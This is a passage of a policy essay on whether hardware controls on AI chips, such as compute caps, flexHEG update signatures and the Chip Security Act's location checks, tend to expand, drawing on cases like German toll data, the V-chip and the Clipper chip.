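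Suppose she values a cap at 5 if it never falls, but thinks each tenfold reduction would lower that value by 2. If the law cuts the cap threefold each year for four years, the value falls by about 3.8, so she should vote for the law. If it cuts the cap tenfold each year, the value falls by 8, so she should vote against it. She may reject the schedule as too harsh, but she can't complain that the law led to something she hadn't agreed to.

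Whether lowering the cap makes it stricter also depends on what she thinks it limits. If it limits capability, lowering the number keeps the limit where it was, because four years after the cap begins, a developer restricted to 400 chips could train a model as good as the one that took 32,000 at the start, and for much less money. If she supported the cap because it would affect only a few giant companies, lowering the number makes it much stricter, since it then covers universities and start-ups that it used to leave alone. Both descriptions are accurate, so supporters who call the cap narrow should say how many people they expect it to cover in five years.

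A slippery slope is more likely if the law tells an agency to hold capability constant and lets it work out the compute limit. The agency could choose g = 1.9, which would allow a 90-day run on 2,500 chips after four years, or g = 3, which would allow the same length of run on only 400. Published research supports either choice. Officials who wanted a stricter limit for other reasons could get it by choosing the higher estimate.

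If the law doesn't address algorithms, supporters will have to return to the legislature once the cap has lost its effect, and Volokh's voting problem could then arise. Some legislators who opposed the original cap may prefer a stricter one to a system of tamper-proof chips, inspectors and signing keys that no longer prevents anything. Others may decide to abolish the system. The companies that the first cap restricted will probably side with those who want to abolish it, and smaller developers who had been exempt will have a new reason to join them.

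Volokh suggests pairing a first step with an assurance against the later one. For a cap that falls on a schedule, the assurance could be a floor, such as 10^25 FLOP, that only a new vote can lower. At g = 3, the cap would reach that floor in about two years, when a 90-day run could still use about 3,200 chips. The legislator would get another vote before the cap affected most universities, though some of her colleagues might by then be unwilling to let the cap become outdated.

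## What has kept some controls narrow

Cleanfeed, Eurodac and CALEA are well known because they expanded. People rarely write about a control that keeps its original scope, so a list of famous cases makes expansion look more common than it is. The controls that stayed narrow also show what can prevent expansion. The most useful cases are those where somebody powerful wanted the control expanded but it stayed narrow.

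### German truck tolls

Since January 2005, Germany has charged heavy lorries for the distance they drive on its motorways. Most of these lorries carry a device that works out its position by satellite. The operator, Toll Collect, therefore holds records of where and when much of the country's freight has travelled, and detectives would often like to see them.

The Bundestag bill that introduced Germany's lorry toll allowed the toll data to be used only for collecting and enforcing the toll. This restriction failed its first test in August 2003, before the government had collected any tolls. In a case about a stolen container lorry with a Toll Collect device on board, a court in Gummersbach read the restriction narrowly, in light of police powers over telecommunications data, and ordered the seizure of the toll data.

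Germany's federal data protection commissioner asked for a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence to the toll act that forbids anyone to pass on, use or seize toll data under any other law. At the time, the general data protection act let public bodies hand over personal data for prosecuting crimes, and the code of criminal procedure gave the police further powers. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), an opinion by the German parliament's research service, explains that the toll act overrides both laws because it is more specific and because parliament had deliberately ruled out their use.

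Prosecutors soon encountered the ban while investigating a lorry driver who had used the vehicle to kill someone. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages thought the ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but saw no sign of that in this case. They suggested, however, that parliament consider adopting the exceptions in general data protection law.

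*Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, reports that the interior minister was preparing a bill to lift the restriction. In *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, the group made a slippery slope argument against the idea, asking why the police would not soon use the data to catch speeding drivers if they could use it to prosecute crimes.

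Two criminal cases led to more requests for access to German toll data. Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired at other vehicles on German motorways. Police caught him after setting up their own number-plate readers, and the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office then called for access to toll data. In 2017, Austrian toll records helped investigators identify a lorry driver who had killed one woman in Germany and another in Austria, and the justice minister of Baden-Württemberg wanted investigators to have access to German records too.

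The ban has survived all of this and is now part of the Federal Trunk Road Toll Act of 2011. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), an amending law of December 2025, did not change it. Toll Collect's *Data protection* states that the law strictly prohibits passing the data to third parties, and Toll Collect does not list the police among the recipients. Toll Collect uses the data for statistics and traffic management only after anonymizing it. BALM, the federal office that supervises the toll, also releases anonymous figures for each stretch of road.

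The toll at first applied only to lorries of at least 12 tonnes on motorways, but it has covered all federal trunk roads since 2018 and most lorries above 3.5 tonnes since July 2024. Under the 2025 amendment, officials who check a lorry that has a satellite device can read up to ten hours of changes in the device's status, with the time and place of each, and can obtain more data for up to 90 minutes afterwards. The ban has stopped the toll system from being used for a new purpose, but it was never meant to stop wider coverage or more detailed records for the toll. A similar clause in a law on compute caps would protect a company from having its licence used against it in a trade dispute, but would not stop the government from capping more chips.

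A purpose clause doesn't always hold. Eurodac's founding regulation had one too, and it failed. The German clause had some advantages. Since a 1983 ruling on the census, Germany's Constitutional Court has treated control over one's personal data as a fundamental right, and any law that compels people to provide data must say precisely what the data is for. Unlike asylum seekers, lorry owners are also an organised industry and can vote. And when a court found a gap in the clause, parliament closed the gap within about a year, before the police had come to rely on it.

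Because of the ban, the police had to build their own system to find the motorway gunman, and the Austrian case suggests that toll records can help to solve murders. A legislator who wants an equally firm clause for chips has to accept that it will one day block officials who have a good reason to break it.

### The V-chip

The V-chip is a circuit that reads the rating sent with a television programme and blocks the picture if the rating is above a level the owner has chosen. Congress mandated it in 1996, and since January 2000 manufacturers have had to include it in every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the mandate as government censorship. It was reasonable to worry that a government that had required a blocking device in new televisions would later decide what the device blocked.

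That didn't happen. The television industry wrote the ratings, though Congress had threatened to have others write them if it refused. Each household decides whether to switch the V-chip on, and in a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, only 16 per cent of parents said they had ever used it.

A control that works badly can create demand for a stricter one, as the V-chip did. In 2007 the FCC told Congress that the V-chip was not doing enough to protect children from violence on television, and suggested that Congress could confine violent programmes to certain hours. Congress instead ordered a study of newer blocking technology, which led to no new mandate.

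American free speech law made direct limits on programmes risky, and the V-chip made later limits slightly harder to impose by giving judges another argument against them. When a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's policy on indecent broadcasts in 2010, it noted that parents could already block programmes with the chip. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside and decided the case on narrower grounds.

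The V-chip's function can change somewhat, because the FCC requires digital televisions to be able to accept a revised rating system. It stayed narrow mainly because the television's owner controls it and few people in or out of government had much use for it. It is therefore weak evidence that a compute cap would stay narrow, since officials would have control of the cap and might badly want to use it.

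### Banknotes and yellow dots

Many colour copiers and printers contain two separate controls against counterfeiting. One only blocks certain copies, while the other leaves a record.

In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out that some colour copiers refuse to copy anything with a pattern of five small rings found on banknotes. Two years later Adobe admitted that it had added a banknote detector, supplied by a group of central banks, to Photoshop. The Associated Press reported that angry customers complained of censorship and feared restrictions on other images, such as copyrighted or adult material.

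More than twenty years later, the detectors still look for banknotes. They could not be used to recognise copyrighted work, despite plenty of demand for machines that could, because they look for features that central banks design into their notes. YouTube had to build a different system to find copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The detectors also send no reports, so there are no records for the police to request. The only easy way to extend their use is to print the rings on some other document, which some copiers will then refuse to copy.

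The second control is a grid of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers added them to help trace counterfeiters, and few customers knew about them until 2004. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one manufacturer's version. It warned that governments could use the dots to identify people who print anonymous leaflets.

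In 2017 a news site published a scan of a leaked National Security Agency report. Outsiders read the tracking dots in the scan and announced the printer's serial number and when someone had printed the report. The dots may not have mattered to the investigation, because the FBI said it found the source, Reality Winner, by checking which six employees had printed the report and which of them had emailed the site. Still, people with no connection to counterfeiting or the police had read information that manufacturers added to catch counterfeiters.

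Other known cases are rare, perhaps because a serial number is little use without sales records linking it to a buyer, or because investigators don't publicise their methods. Nothing about the dots themselves limits who can use them or for what purpose. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released software that hides the dots, but it only helps people who already know about them.

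A fixed pod of chips is like the banknote detector, because it can block one thing and nobody can change it to block another. The full log of an operation counter is more like the dots, because anyone who obtains it can see which chips worked on a model, regardless of why the log was kept.

### Signatures from every approver

An updatable chip can't rely on a fixed function, so the flexHEG papers propose other barriers. The first is to require several parties to sign every change. In Petrie and Aarne's description, the guarantee processor would hold a list of the approvers' public keys. When an update arrived, it would compute a hash of the update and check each signature against the listed keys, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list. It would install the update only if at least k of the n approvers had signed. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie prefer, the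 approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign.

Suppose five approvers decide independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an abusive rule and an 80 per cent chance of accepting a sound one. If all five must approve, the abusive rule passes with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2 per cent, and the sound one with probability 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. For lower thresholds, we add up the chances of every combination with enough approvals.

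| Signatures needed | Abusive rule passes | Sound rule passes | Abusive rule passes at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 74% | 46% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 33% | 5% |

The last column covers five years in which somebody proposes the abusive rule in every quarterly update. It assumes each decision is independent, which exaggerates the danger, since an approver who refused last time will probably refuse again. But it shows why a 16 per cent chance is not small when updates are routine.

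Unanimity blocks two-thirds of sound rules in this example, including some that would correct mistakes. It also keeps out most abusive rules, but if one gets through, removing it takes another update, which an approver who benefits from the rule can block by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie point out that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant approver decides how cautious the whole system is, and that adding approvers makes agreement slower.

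They doubt that major states would accept anything less than a veto. Where a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state can block it alone only if it has at least n − k + 1 votes. If a rule needs three of five votes, for example, blocking it takes three. If a state had fewer, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip that only it uses. Smaller states could share a single approver's key, which would give them some say without adding many vetoes.

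The table also assumes that every change needs the same number of signatures. If lowering the cap within a preset range takes only three signatures, as Petrie and Aarne's proposal would allow, the first row applies to that change, even if a new kind of rule requires more. Changes to the approval rules themselves should be at least as hard to make as any other change.

For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest reversing the requirement. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough to run a chip, so owners would lose the use of their chips only if all those states refused. If five states each had an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a company, all five would refuse it about 0.2 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the most lenient state could license owners whom the other four have good reason to stop.

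### Why approvers won't be independent

These figures depend heavily on the approvers deciding independently. Governments may all be reacting to the same AI incident, perhaps using intelligence from one of them. Some are allies, and a powerful state can offer trade or protection in return for approval.

Suppose that one-fifth of the time there is a crisis, in which each approver would accept the abusive rule with a probability of 90 per cent. The rest of the time each would accept it with a probability of 15 per cent. Each approver's overall chance of accepting it is still 30 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance that all five accept it is now

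0.2 × 0.9^5 + 0.8 × 0.15^5 ≈ 0.118

or about 12 per cent, nearly fifty times the earlier figure. Under three-of-five it rises only from 16 to 22 per cent. Unanimity is still safer, but it loses most of its advantage in a crisis, when governments are most likely to propose drastic rules.

The approvers would also share some interests against people who hold no key. If they are all governments, they will guard against rules that favour one state over another. But a rule that let every government inspect what its own companies and universities compute might suit all five. The chance that each accepts such a rule is closer to 90 per cent than 30, so more governments would add little protection. Approvers with different interests, such as a court or an association of chip owners, might help more. Aarne and Petrie mention that multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to get a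 vote, but expect the main approvers to be states.

### Updates that expire

A flexHEG chip locks if its firmware expires before the owner installs an update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions expire after perhaps one month, and later ones after three months or longer once the firmware is stable. Without such deadlines, a state could delay updating until its rivals had installed a stricter rule, and then be the only one still able to break it.

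Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware version it may run. Short-lived licences bring new rules into force sooner but are more trouble for operators, particularly those who keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no data can leak out.

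When updates expire and need every approver's signature, any one approver can stop all the chips by doing nothing. Suppose each of five approvers independently signs a routine renewal 99 per cent of the time. All five sign a given renewal 95 per cent of the time, but over five years of quarterly renewals, the chance that at least one renewal fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie note that an approver might also refuse on purpose, holding out for concessions as the deadline approaches. In the worst case they describe, a state that has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

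Their solution is to require fewer approvers to extend the current update than to approve a new one. If any three of the five can extend it, and each still signs 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a lapse in five years falls to about 1 in 5,000. The chips then keep running under the old rules while the approvers argue about new ones.

Extensions also let bad rules continue. Three approvers who like an abusive rule can renew it every quarter, even if the other two now regret signing it. A legislator who relied on expiry as a sunset clause, ending a control unless everyone renewed it, would lose that protection.

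If a single approver can grant an extension, cheating becomes possible. An approver could publicly sign a stricter update and secretly sign an extension of the old one, then use the old one in some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that a stricter update existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

- The system could require more signatures for an extension. But with three blocs and two signatures required, any two can threaten to shut down the third.
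- Chips could prove which version they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. A state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit, and run them in secret.
- Each approver's signing key could be kept inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. How this would work is still a research question.

They also consider accepting the veto, because if advanced AI could endanger everybody, perhaps its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. They think the veto would be more practical if it applied only to research chips, so that hospitals and other users of finished models wouldn't lose service in a diplomatic dispute. But a critic who had accepted a unanimity requirement as protection against new rules would have reason to object, because the requirement would now let one government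 halt AI research everywhere.

### A guaranteed minimum of computing

Locking a chip is a weaker threat if the chip can still do some things. Under a baseline ruleset, a chip whose firmware or licence had expired would fall back on a permanent set of modest permissions that no approver could take away. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights.

They suggest two kinds of permission. A chip that could confirm it belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside could run anything. Authorities could also permanently sign particular tasks as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve customers might then never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

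This minimum would limit the damage from a deadlock or a vindictive licensing office. Aarne and Petrie think it might also make majority voting more acceptable, because a state that disliked a new rule could refuse it and keep only the minimum. They doubt major states would be satisfied with the minimum, because relying on it would shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

If nobody can withdraw a permission, nobody can fix a flaw in it without the chip owner's cooperation. If an attacker found a way to make a large cluster look like many small ones, the loophole would last as long as the chips. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later, when its permission could not be withdrawn. The permitted minimum is also hard to set. According to Petrie and Aarne, a generous minimum leaves little for the rules to control, and a very low one is almost the same as none.

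Improving algorithms make the choice harder. Suppose the minimum lets anyone run 16 H100 chips freely. At the speed used in the earlier calculations, those chips perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after four years the same run will achieve what once took 81 times as many operations. That is about 4 × 10^24, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. A fixed right to compute would therefore become more valuable to ordinary users and more worrying to officials each year.

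Aarne and Petrie think baseline rulesets would be very hard to implement in early versions of flexHEG, though designers could perhaps add them later. Early users would therefore have no baseline to fall back on when the approval process was least tested.

### One-way rules and rules about rules

A ratchet allows the rules on a chip to become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie consider it easier to build than other limits on future rules, because designers can get nearly the same result by leaving out forced updates. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them something they wanted, and could ignore one that lowered the cap or made the chip report to an authority.

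A ratchet addresses the fear of a stricter cap more directly than any other barrier, but it has drawbacks for both sides. Officials couldn't tighten the rules if new evidence showed that smaller training runs were dangerous, or make the scheduled reductions discussed in the last section. They also couldn't make owners fix a security flaw, and an owner who benefited from the flaw would keep it.

A ratchet also gives officials a reason to start with strict rules. If they can loosen a limit later but never tighten it, and are unsure where it should be, the cautious choice is to set it low. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major incident. The first chips might refuse every task above a moderate size, and approvers would then add exceptions for tasks they had found safe. Almost all the world's other chips would still be unrestricted, so the new ones might go first to data centres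 that only run approved models. Research would move to the new chips gradually, after a pause.

A legislator might reject such a strict first step even with a guarantee that it would never get stricter. The ratchet would also cover only the chips that had it, so a later government could require the next generation of chips to start with a lower cap. And if the original firmware required a licence for large runs, an authority could still refuse one without changing the rules on the chip.

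The most ambitious barrier would let a ruleset restrict the content of later rulesets. This was part of researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG. Chips would enforce agreed rules without any authority knowing who owned the chips or where they were, and no update could make them report back.

Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because programmers would first have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely. Aarne and Petrie give an even harder example, a rule that no future ruleset may disadvantage particular states.

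Permanent firmware could enforce a numerical floor by rejecting any update that sets the cap below 10^25 FLOP. But an update could still tighten the limit by changing what the chip counts, so designers would have to make the counting method permanent too, including any mistakes in it.

There is also a political difficulty. Petrie and colleagues observe that even if the technology worked, rulemakers might not choose to limit their own power. The first rulemakers would have to give up a power that they or their successors might want in an emergency. German legislators gave up such a power over toll data, but they could have changed the law back, whereas a mistake in permanent firmware would be much harder to undo.

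### Leaving out the power to block

Signatures and expiry dates are fairly practical but can fail through collusion or deadlock. A guaranteed minimum and rules about future rules would offer firmer protection, but according to the flexHEG papers, neither is likely to be ready early. Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is probably to configure the devices for verification, without any mechanism for forced updates.

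Aarne and Petrie think this would also make an international agreement more stable. Suppose two rival states have agreed to hold back, and one considers breaking the agreement to race ahead. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each state and winning the race 1.5, and let losing or a catastrophe be worth nothing. If the state that defects first has a probability w of winning, and the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, defecting is worth

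1.5 × w × (1 − c)

If w is 0.75 and there is no risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.125, so it is advantageous. A risk of about 11 per cent is enough to remove that advantage. Aarne and Petrie, using similar assumptions, calculate a threshold of around 10 per cent. If w is only 0.6, defecting is worth at most 0.9, so it isn't advantageous even with no risk of catastrophe.

The choice of hardware affects w. Under a verification agreement, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing the same day. If its chips enforce shared rules, it must first get around its own restrictions, while the rival, which has already done so, builds a lead. The rival could also refuse to sign any update that would release the others. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make major states reject binding rules on their chips.

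Like the yellow dots, verification has the weakness of producing information that a government may later want for something else. But verification is deliberate, and Aarne and Petrie stress that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. They couldn't safely refuse a legal one, so how much this protects them depends on what the law lets a government ask for. A clause like the German one, or limits like those in the Chip Security Act, could restrict that.

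Petrie and colleagues also allow for binding commitments, which are somewhere between proof and outside control. An owner could lock its own chips to a rule, such as a cap of 10^26 FLOP for a year, and prove to others that it had done so. Two rivals could each commit a few chips, check the other's commitment, and then commit more. If each promised to renew well before the year was up, a failure to renew would give the other some warning. Nobody else could tighten the rule while it was in force, and it would expire automatically. A government could still pressure companies into making such commitments, but it would have to do so again each time they expired.

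Verification would not be enough if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do irreparable harm, before others could respond. Aarne and Petrie estimate that with nearly continuous checking, a violation would have to succeed within hours, which they did not consider very plausible in April 2025. If AI progress makes it more plausible, there will be a stronger case for chips that can block a forbidden training run, and a greater need for barriers that early versions of flexHEG would probably lack.

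## The American dispute over chip controls, 2024 to 2026

The Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to provide some way of checking that smugglers haven't diverted the chips. It would not limit training compute. But Congress has come closer to passing it than any other requirement for control mechanisms on AI chips, and opponents have attacked it partly for what they think it could lead to. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times, so the drafts show what happened to the provisions that a slippery slope argument would target.

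### What the critics claim

On 5 August 2025, five days after Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, the company published a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber wrote that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to software that monitors chips with the owner's knowledge and consent.

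The warning about hackers is a security claim, and the one about trust is mainly commercial. Both are reasons to think a kill switch is bad in itself. But the Chip Security Act required location checks, so Reber's post counts against the Act only if location checks make kill switches more likely, which Reber didn't argue.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has also argued against kill switches for AI. In the formula used earlier, such arguments help a legislator estimate the harm of the later step. She still has to estimate how much the first step raises the probability of the later one, and she could agree with the case against kill switches and still vote for location checks.

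In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected directly to the first step, calling the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. This is closest to a commercial claim, since companies can't export if they can't meet the requirements.

| Claim | Made by | Kind | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kill switch would give attackers a single target | Nvidia | Security | Attackers can steal or imitate whatever triggers it |
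| Buyers would lose trust in American chips | Nvidia | Commercial | Buyers have an alternative that is good enough |
| Chinese firms could advertise "tracking-free" chips | ITI | Commercial | Buyers mind tracking enough to accept a slower chip |
| Tracking is untested and may be infeasible | Semiconductor Industry Association | Mainly commercial | Even the easiest permitted method fails |
| Location checks would lead to remote disabling | Implied by answering a tracking bill with an attack on kill switches | Slope | Officials would find disabling easier to require, and would want to |

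The commercial claims are hard to test because the US government rarely changes one policy at a time. In July 2026, senators moved to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, together with two measures restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China condemned the move, but China would surely have objected to the sales restrictions alone.

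### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed the encryption, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves of the chip's key could read it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask the agencies for the halves and use them to listen in.

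In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that a user could send a block of data that was useless to the police but that the receiving chip would accept as genuine. The chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. Blaze estimated that finding one would take about 42 minutes on average with the hardware he tested.

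The flaw in Clipper let users escape surveillance while keeping the encryption, but it didn't let strangers listen to their calls. Clipper is therefore good evidence that people can find ways around a control built into a chip, but weaker evidence for Reber's fear that enemies would seize the control and use it. Keeping so many keys in two places did create that danger, but the chip never became common enough for anyone to find out how serious it was.

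The Clipper chip example supports Nvidia's argument better on the question of trust. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 per cent of respondents opposed the chip once they had heard what it did. Few people outside government bought the telephones that contained it, and the scheme was effectively dead within about three years.

Because Clipper failed before it spread, it can't show whether a successful control would have expanded. Critics did make a slippery slope argument at the time. They suspected that Clipper, which the government called voluntary, would become compulsory. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained a 1993 government briefing paper which argued that such technical solutions would work only if they were "incorporated into all encryption products", and that this would require legislation. So some officials had compulsion in mind from the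 start. They presumably wanted it because criminals would buy other encryption. This is the enforcement-need mechanism, operating before the first control was in use.

Officials tried again by other means. From the end of 1996, they let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if the companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The critics had correctly identified what some officials wanted, but Congress never required key recovery at home, and by early 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption.

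### Can a chip show where it is?

A location check by "ping" relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so

distance to the chip ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre. The owner can make a chip seem further away, by delaying its response, but not closer.

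A fast answer is therefore strong evidence of the chip's location, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The method is also much less useful for a data centre near the Chinese border. It locates the chip without identifying the user, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting time on chips in Malaysia.

The most serious weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracted it could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer the server while shipping the chip elsewhere. Location checks therefore create a need for better protection against tampering, which every draft of the Act requires officials to study.

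The best evidence that tracking is feasible is a secondhand account of what Nvidia's representatives said. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that they had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible, but his account is believable because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

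The trade association may still have had a point about some products. Nvidia's engineers can be confident about Nvidia's latest chips without knowing whether every company's exports could pass the checks, or how easily a determined smuggler could defeat them. But "potentially infeasible" is a weak claim about the whole Act, because a company could comply without any ping, through inspections of the data centre or regular statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in committee would require about $12 million of federal spending between 2026 and 2031, not counting what companies would spend.

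Some people think the Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, Rehman (2026) complains that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so smugglers could prepare for them. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the Act passes and smuggling continues, critics like Rehman will demand a stricter law.

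### The defenders' replies

Supporters describe the Act only as a measure against smuggling. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a campaign group's appeal to members of Congress, describes it as requiring technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said at the time that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

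That tells a worried legislator what today's supporters want, but a later Commerce Department may have other aims.

A more technical reply is that software that only reports a chip's location could never affect how the chip runs. Answering a ping only requires reading a message and signing it. If the program runs on the server beside the chip, under the owner's control, and can only read data, it cannot slow or stop the chip. Nvidia described its own monitoring software as read-only.

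"Never" is too strong, though, because software can change. If the check is part of the chip's firmware, whoever signs firmware updates can replace a program that reports the chip's location with one that shuts the chip down in the wrong place. Nvidia can already issue new firmware, so the location check doesn't create that power, but it does add a trusted way to establish where the chip is, which any geographical shut-off would need. In the ledger set out earlier, the check starts as a verification-only control, and how far it stays one depends on where the software runs and who can update it.

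A government could also order the manufacturer to withhold updates or repairs from any chip that failed a check. The check would still be read-only, but failing it would eventually affect how well the chip ran.

Nvidia's distinction between optional software and built-in controls also weakens if a government makes the software a condition of export. Owners can decline the program today, but they would then have no real choice, and Reber's test was the owner's consent. The program would still be far less dangerous than a kill switch.

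Defenders also argue that tracking could lead to looser controls, because officials who could see where chips were might let companies sell more of them abroad. The first draft of the Act expressed this hope, and later drafts would have Commerce recommend ways to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. That slope would favour exporters, much like the 1996 bargain over encryption. But Commerce would only have to make recommendations. The Act's companion in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress may well adopt both tracking and tighter sales limits.

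### The first draft

A slippery slope argument against the earliest version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) needed little guesswork about later steps, because the bill described them. The bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. It also required Commerce and the Defense Department to study, within a year, which other measures to add.

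The study had to cover "workload verification methods", meaning ways of checking what a chip is computing. It also had to cover ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which would presumably include slowing them or switching them off, and any other method that Commerce thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study.

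The reasons for adding mechanisms were just as broad, and included achieving "any national security or foreign policy objective" that Commerce considered appropriate. If Commerce wanted leverage in a trade dispute, it could have argued that leverage was a foreign policy objective and required chips to include a mechanism for exerting it. Congress would have received a report but would not have had to vote on the requirement.

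Critics who said in May 2025 that location tracking might lead to kill switches had a strong case, because the bill required an agency to consider something close to a kill switch, gave it the power to impose one, and set a deadline for doing so.

### How the text changed

Sponsors removed the most alarming items within ten weeks. A marked-up revision of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, drops both workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips. It adds that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) The revision also rules out any duty to require location checks that depend on special hardware, and limits the Act to chips marketed for AI data centres.

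Bill Huizenga, the Act's main sponsor in the House, prepared the next version, a discussion draft dated 29 August 2025, for that year's defence bill. This draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept those changes. It was plainly unfinished, since the section on Commerce's register of chips still contained a drafter's question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

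On 28 June 2026, Huizenga offered a fuller version as an amendment to the following year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 revision | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study workload checks and ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Yes | Struck out | No | No |
| Study any other method of preventing unauthorised use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
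| Add mechanisms for any security or foreign policy aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impose the mechanisms that Commerce settles on | Must | Must | Must | May |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | No duty to require them | No duty to require them | No duty to require them |
| Who must supply information for the register | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | The same | The same | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |

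The change from "must" to "may" matters less than it seems. Under the first draft, Commerce had to impose only the mechanisms it had judged appropriate. The new wording lets it reject a mechanism it judges appropriate, perhaps because the industry objects. An agency that wants to go further can do so under either version.

Dropping the foreign policy aim is a more substantial concession. The 2026 amendment instead lists narrower purposes for adding mechanisms, such as detecting diversion, improving compliance with export law and responding to feedback from industry. But it also lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties in light of "foreign policy objectives", so the department could demand a stricter check from one country's data centres than from another's.

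Every version would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. The 2025 text would have required only companies with an export licence or other authorisation to supply the information, but the 2026 amendment extends that requirement to almost everyone who handles the chips. The amendment has no equivalent of the German toll law's ban on using the records for other purposes.

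### What the kill-switch clause does

The clause on kill switches provides only that nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require them, so the law may still permit Commerce to do so. But the clause reads like a ban, and supporters can easily present it as one.

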